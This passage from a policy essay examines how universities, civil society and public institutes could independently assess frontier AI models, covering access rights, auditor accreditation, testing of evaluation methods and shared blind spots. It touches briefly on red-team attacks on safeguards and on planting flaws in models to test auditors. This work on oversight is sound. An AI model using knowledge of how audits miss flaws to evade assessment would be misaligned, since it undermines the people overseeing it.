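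Access to the model itself is harder to provide. Anonymising a dataset makes it safer to share, but there is no equivalent for a model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. If someone stole a copy, the developer couldn't get it back. Researchers with a right to test frontier models would therefore have to run their tests on the developer's computers and receive only scores and checked excerpts. This resembles Article 40's secure systems, except that the checks would be for dangerous instructions as well as personal details.

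Such a system would protect the model, but the developer could still undermine the experiment by altering the model after seeing the research team's questions. TikTok, by contrast, can't change what it recommended to teenagers last year once it learns what a team is looking for. The law would therefore have to make the developer keep an unaltered copy of the model. The copy would also be needed because 80 working days for a decision and up to 30 more days for objections add up to almost five months, and by then the developer may well have released a newer model.

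Frontier developers would also raise the trade secrets objection much more often. A platform can usually describe what its users saw without revealing how its ranking works, but a frontier developer could plausibly call most training records and model internals trade secrets. Article 40's requirement to propose an alternative would help. If a team asked for a version of a model without safeguards, the developer might offer to run the team's virology questions on that version and return only the scores. A regulator would need technical staff to judge whether that alternative was good enough for the study.

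The team's duty to publish would need limits as well. The team could report how often an attack on a model's safeguards succeeded, but leave out the wording if the attack still worked. Someone would also have to pay for the computing, since running AI agents for weeks costs much more than looking up old records.

The AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model with help from its scientific panel or other independent experts, but the Commission decides when to do this and what to investigate. A professor can't start such an evaluation herself, though she can apply for TikTok's data. The free access that developers promise some evaluators under the EU's code of practice doesn't solve this problem, because the developers choose who gets it. Kalkar and colleagues likewise complain that independent evaluation in general relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

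The Digital Services Act may give researchers some limited access that the AI Act doesn't. Some of the 49 applications concern AI features on the designated platforms. European researchers could therefore get internal data about how people use a chatbot inside a social network before they have any right to test the model behind it.

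## Five proposals for the role of universities and civil society

Most people who write about AI assessment would give universities and civil society some role, but they disagree about what it should be. Outside researchers could become official assessors, test the assessors' methods, use legal rights of their own to investigate developers, work alongside a public institute, or leave the most demanding assessments to specialists. A country could adopt several of these proposals at once, but a single research group has less choice, because a group that assesses Google's models for a fee can't also independently check that assessment.

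### Academics as accredited assessors

Brundage and colleagues want to accredit the people who audit frontier developers, and they single out academics as recruits. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. Professors, post-docs and graduate students already have many of the technical skills, and some would welcome the income. Brundage and colleagues call this pool "impossible to ignore", because without it the profession might not find enough disinterested auditors quickly.

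Academics could also take part in audits without a certificate. They could do limited technical work on an audit team, so a virologist could judge a set of biology tests without learning to audit a company. A university might also lend a researcher to an assessor for a year while keeping her job open. In either role, academics would see internal records that people with ordinary accounts cannot.

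She would also have to keep those records confidential, and she might have little influence over the assessment. Adan and colleagues found this pattern in a study of three joint testing exercises by an international network of public AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated data into Kiswahili, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. A professor on a commercial audit team might similarly write excellent questions but have no say over which answers the public sees.

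Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, which would help. Their plan also needs only some academics to work as auditors. A university's computer scientists could do so while its sociologists continued to study the same models as outsiders. But the university might then have a financial reason to want the sociologists to avoid offending a valuable client.

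### Academics as testers of the tests

An assessor can follow a method perfectly and still learn nothing if the method doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues would have "validation institutions" check the methods. These could be academic laboratories, measurement institutes or standards bodies. They would study what each method can show and under what conditions, then publish their protocols so that others could repeat the work. IVOs would assess the models, and would have to say when no reliable method existed for a question.

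Other fields already check their assessment methods. Forensic scientists have reviewed the evidence behind their examination methods, and American guidance on nuclear licensing calls for comparing computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. In AI, a laboratory might test whether a model that behaves well in a simulated workplace also behaves well in a real one. Such work could catch flaws like the one in the industry's BPA study, which used mice that reacted only to high doses of oestrogen, before a regulator relied on the result.

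Universities are well suited to this work because they can publish the results, take longer than a release schedule allows, and often work without a developer's secrets. Kalkar and colleagues don't forbid a university from becoming an IVO, but they argue that an IVO can't credibly certify its own methods, so a laboratory that took both jobs would create the conflict of interest they want to avoid.

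However, the plan offers less replication than it seems to. Validation institutions would receive only anonymous, combined findings from IVOs. Full reports would go to the company and the body that oversees IVOs, and also to a regulator or court if corrective action was required. A university laboratory might learn that a certain kind of test often fails, but it couldn't show that an IVO had misread its test results for a particular Google model.

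The oversight body could solve this by hiring academics to carry out its quality checks on randomly chosen assessments. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators by hiding simulated cases among their ordinary work. A university could build a model with a planted flaw and see whether an IVO found it. Enough of these trials would let regulators estimate how many flaws assessors miss.

### Outsiders with rights of their own

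*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields such as finance, food and medicine. Every system surveyed gave auditors some access to confidential information. Outsiders who study AI often have none, and companies have threatened some of them with legal action. Raji and colleagues propose that an oversight board vet outsiders and then arrange limited access for them. They cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition programs through a special interface that protects the programs themselves.

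They wouldn't reserve this access for academics, who may choose questions for their novelty rather than their importance to the people affected. Public-interest groups, law firms and journalists could qualify too. Audit reports would go into a register, with summaries open to the public or to vetted applicants, so a company couldn't hide an unfavorable one. Anyone who sold a company's secrets to a competitor could lose their credentials.

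The best argument for outside audits is their record. Before 2019, NIST's regular face-recognition tests didn't measure differences between demographic groups, so for years it overlooked that Asian and African American people could be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Gender Shades, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, drew attention to demographic differences in commercial face analysis. Repeated outside audits also revealed that Facebook was still discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements after it had said it would stop.

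The auditor hired by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, had less freedom. The auditor reviewed the documents for a single assessment and didn't independently test the company's data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Raji and colleagues deliberately left open whether their reforms should come through legislation. The safe-harbour proposal and Article 40 of the Digital Services Act have since shown what legal rights might look like. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) gives another reason for such rights. A prominent American law school, with its own experts on AI governance, nearly bought an AI product under a licence that forbade any "test or review" of it. Negotiators got the clause removed at the last minute, but a less careful buyer might have signed it.

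Giving outsiders access to models has become riskier since 2022, so the access researchers get should depend on the question they are studying. A study of bias in hiring doesn't need a model that will write malicious software, and the researchers might need only a stable version of the product and a promise that the developer won't close their account. Only dangerous questions would need supervised tests on the developer's computers.

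### A public institute as the main assessor

A Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint argues that the UK's AI Security Institute is the watchdog that AI executives have been asking for. It has no commercial conflicts of interest and works at a useful distance from Silicon Valley. The British government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million. It employs more than 100 technical staff from universities, safety organisations and developers, many of whom took a pay cut to join. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more, so the institute could afford dozens a year if it had the access.

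The institute has no right to that access, because developers cooperate voluntarily and it has no power to punish them. Its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and, according to the column, discuss their worries about new models only in private. An academic partner who tested the same models would probably have to sign a similar agreement, so the public couldn't read all of the research it paid for.

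CAISSI, the equivalent American centre, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented an executive order. The centre kept testing models internally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

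AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, cites two former officials who said CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told AP they worried the government might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Coordination is a reasonable aim for a government facing real national security threats, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered with its findings.

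Brundage and colleagues also argue against making governments the main auditors, and prefer private auditors under public supervision. Most governments, they argue, struggle to hire and retain enough experts and to keep up with new models. A government that made the rules, enforced them and did the audits would also have too much control over AI oversight. NIST's experience with face recognition is another reason for caution about government audits, since NIST had no developer to please and still failed to ask an important question.

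A legislature could protect a public institute by fixing its budget for several years and requiring it to publish, and could fund academic partners separately. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would test models before and after release and publish their methods and results. If American universities had been doing this work with the right to publish it themselves, they could have kept publishing when CAISI stopped.

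### Leaving deep assessment to specialists

The case for leaving deep assessment to specialists rests more on current practice than on any explicit proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named a university among their embedded assessors, and cost is a considerable obstacle for universities. Brundage and colleagues, who do want to recruit academics, estimate that even a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. The lower figure is more than four times what West Virginia University received to test its three diesel cars. The most thorough audits could cost several million dollars a year.

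A specialist firm can also set itself up to work on a developer's premises and follow its security rules. A university department has open offices, visiting students and a teaching timetable, and its researchers are used to discussing unfinished work with colleagues. A developer that refuses to let such a department examine its most dangerous model may be worried about security rather than hiding something.

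In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing test developers that are both capable and suitable. Universities often look more suitable than capable. Hatheway reports that private owners control nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. She uses these figures to argue for public investment, but a defender of specialists could use them to argue that universities can't do the work now. Both could be right if building university capacity takes ten years and regulators need assessments next month.

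The value of a shallow university test after a team with deep access has finished depends on whether the university misses the same things as that team, though specialists might say the test isn't worth much.

### How much a weaker second test adds

Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws. A specialist with deep access finds 80 of them and misses 20. If a second team then tests the model,

flaws missed by both = M × (1 − d)

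M is the number of flaws the first team missed, and d is the share of those flaws that the second team finds. The second team's overall success rate can be a poor guide to d, because the two teams may have difficulty with the same flaws.

A university group with black-box access might find only 40 of the 100 flaws. If its errors are independent of the specialist's, it finds 40% of the 20 that the specialist missed, or 8. That leaves 12 hidden flaws instead of 20.

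Now suppose the regulator instead hires a second specialist that also finds 80 flaws overall but shares the first one's methods and outlook. Of the 20 flaws the first specialist missed, 15 appear only in situations that neither thinks to test, such as conversations in Kiswahili. The second specialist finds none of those 15 and 80% of the other 5, so it adds 4 new flaws.

| Second team | Flaws it finds out of 100 | New flaws if its errors are independent | New flaws if it shares the 15 blind spots |
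|---|---|---|---|
| University group with black-box access | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Another specialist with deep access | 80 | 16 | 4 |

The independent university group adds twice as much as the like-minded specialist, although it is only half as good at finding flaws. A specialist with independent errors would add even more (16), so these figures are not a reason to prefer universities as such. A university group that had learned its methods and assumptions from the specialist would add only 2.

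Full independence is a generous assumption, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. If nobody could detect 10 of the 20 missed flaws without looking inside the model, the university group would find 40% of the other 10, adding 4, the same as the like-minded specialist. But a group that deliberately looked where the specialist hadn't could find more than 8.

Weak tests also produce false alarms. If the university group reported 10 flaws that didn't exist along with its 8 new discoveries, fewer than half of its new reports would be right. A regulator that could repeat the tests, as California's did with Volkswagen, could soon tell the real flaws from the false ones, but one that couldn't might ignore all 18 reports.

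These numbers are invented, and regulators lack good estimates of the real ones. Experiments with planted flaws could provide them. Brundage and colleagues also propose measuring whether auditors who receive the same evidence reach the same conclusions. High agreement is usually a good sign, but auditors who share a blind spot will also agree, so for the highest level of assurance they want several teams with "no shared dependencies".

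Common training would probably make accredited academics' assessments more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In an experiment, training and peer review improved both the accuracy and the consistency of inspections. But if every academic took the same course, their remaining mistakes could become more alike, which would make a second opinion less useful.

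### What researchers can find without deep access

Prompting alone can't rule out a hidden ability. Brundage and colleagues add that an assessor with only ordinary access can't detect a system the company hasn't disclosed. Raji and colleagues could reply that outsiders found serious problems in face recognition and advertising with very little help from the companies.

They are partly addressing different questions. Looking inside a model may reveal what it can do, but researchers need to study a product's users to find out whether it helps them. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Stanford researchers, Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor. It tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. The staff liked the tool, and the results looked better than historical averages, but the trial didn't show the time savings the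 researchers had expected. Ho and Martin helped to run the trial, so they aren't neutral about its value. Still, internal access to the model alone could not have provided this result.

Access can also be a problem at public agencies. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency did not provide complete data on time, which hampered later audits. A researcher with full access to a frontier model would have had the same difficulty, because the missing evidence was about how the system had treated people in Michigan.

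### Whether a certificate weakens demand for outside research

A funder or journalist who sees an official certificate may assume that nothing is left to investigate, and a developer can cite it when turning researchers away. Companies already use favourable tests this way. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised itself as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. At the time, it was facing legal action over how it had collected its photos of faces, an issue that an accuracy test could not settle.

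Kalkar and colleagues try to limit this effect by treating an IVO's findings as "evidence, not verdicts". Each finding would apply to one version of a system and one use, and a public statement would list the finding's limitations. Brundage and colleagues want a certificate to lapse automatically when its main assumptions are no longer true. Both measures would make it harder for a company to imply that an assessor had approved everything the company did.

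A certificate can also attract outside research by giving researchers a specific claim to test. West Virginia's road results were striking because the same Volkswagens had passed the official test. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which companies with verified AI systems can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A person harmed by a verified system would have a strong reason to look for researchers who could show that the assessment had missed something.

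Researchers can do more with a certificate whose wording is specific enough to check, such as "this chatbot gives equally accurate advice in English and Spanish", than with one that reads only "meets the standard". Official certificates for AI are too new for anyone to know whether they will reduce outside research or encourage it.

### Whose harms get studied

Kalkar and colleagues criticize the new laws and bills for concentrating on catastrophes and neglecting more common harms. Their example is an AI tutor built on a frontier model. The model's developer might have tested thoroughly whether the model helps with biological weapons, while nobody had checked whether the tutor taught children correctly. Kalkar and colleagues would have an IVO with expertise in education assess the tutor and report to schools, teachers and parents as well as the companies. Two of them also run FRAME, a project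 at Virginia State University that tests AI in real conditions.

A comparison by Brundage and colleagues supports the complaint. They use the term "emergent social phenomena" for harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the encouragement of self-harm. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers don't cover these harms, and the EU code covers them only partly. Brundage and colleagues would include them in audits, but their list of risks leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

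Governments also neglect everyday harms from their own use of AI. Ho and colleagues found that the US Department of Homeland Security had reported 26 uses of AI that could affect people's rights, including facial recognition and the screening of travellers, but its 2025 evaluation plan didn't mention any of them. This neglect is partly due to a lack of money. The US Treasury, for example, employs more than 100,000 people but has fewer than five full-time evaluation staff.

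There is a good argument for concentrating official assessment on catastrophes. If an AI tutor is faulty, pupils and parents can complain and the school can replace it, but a society can't learn by trial and error from an epidemic that a model helped to start. The few people who can assess such risks should arguably spend their time on them and leave everyday harms to universities, consumer groups and the regulators of particular industries.

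That division of labour would leave the specialists' work on catastrophic risk without the independent review that could catch their shared mistakes. It would also leave the study of everyday harms to the researchers with the least money and the weakest rights to data. It would be easier to defend if the law gave universities access to records of how people use AI, and if some university groups had funding to check the specialists' work.

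University researchers can also overlook the people an AI system harms most if they choose what to study by the number of complaints. Raji and colleagues want a national register of AI incidents to help investigators make that choice, but they warn that some people complain less than others. In the US, for example, residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to city hotlines. Raji and colleagues therefore want the register's designers to correct for differences in reporting and to ask minority groups directly about their experiences.
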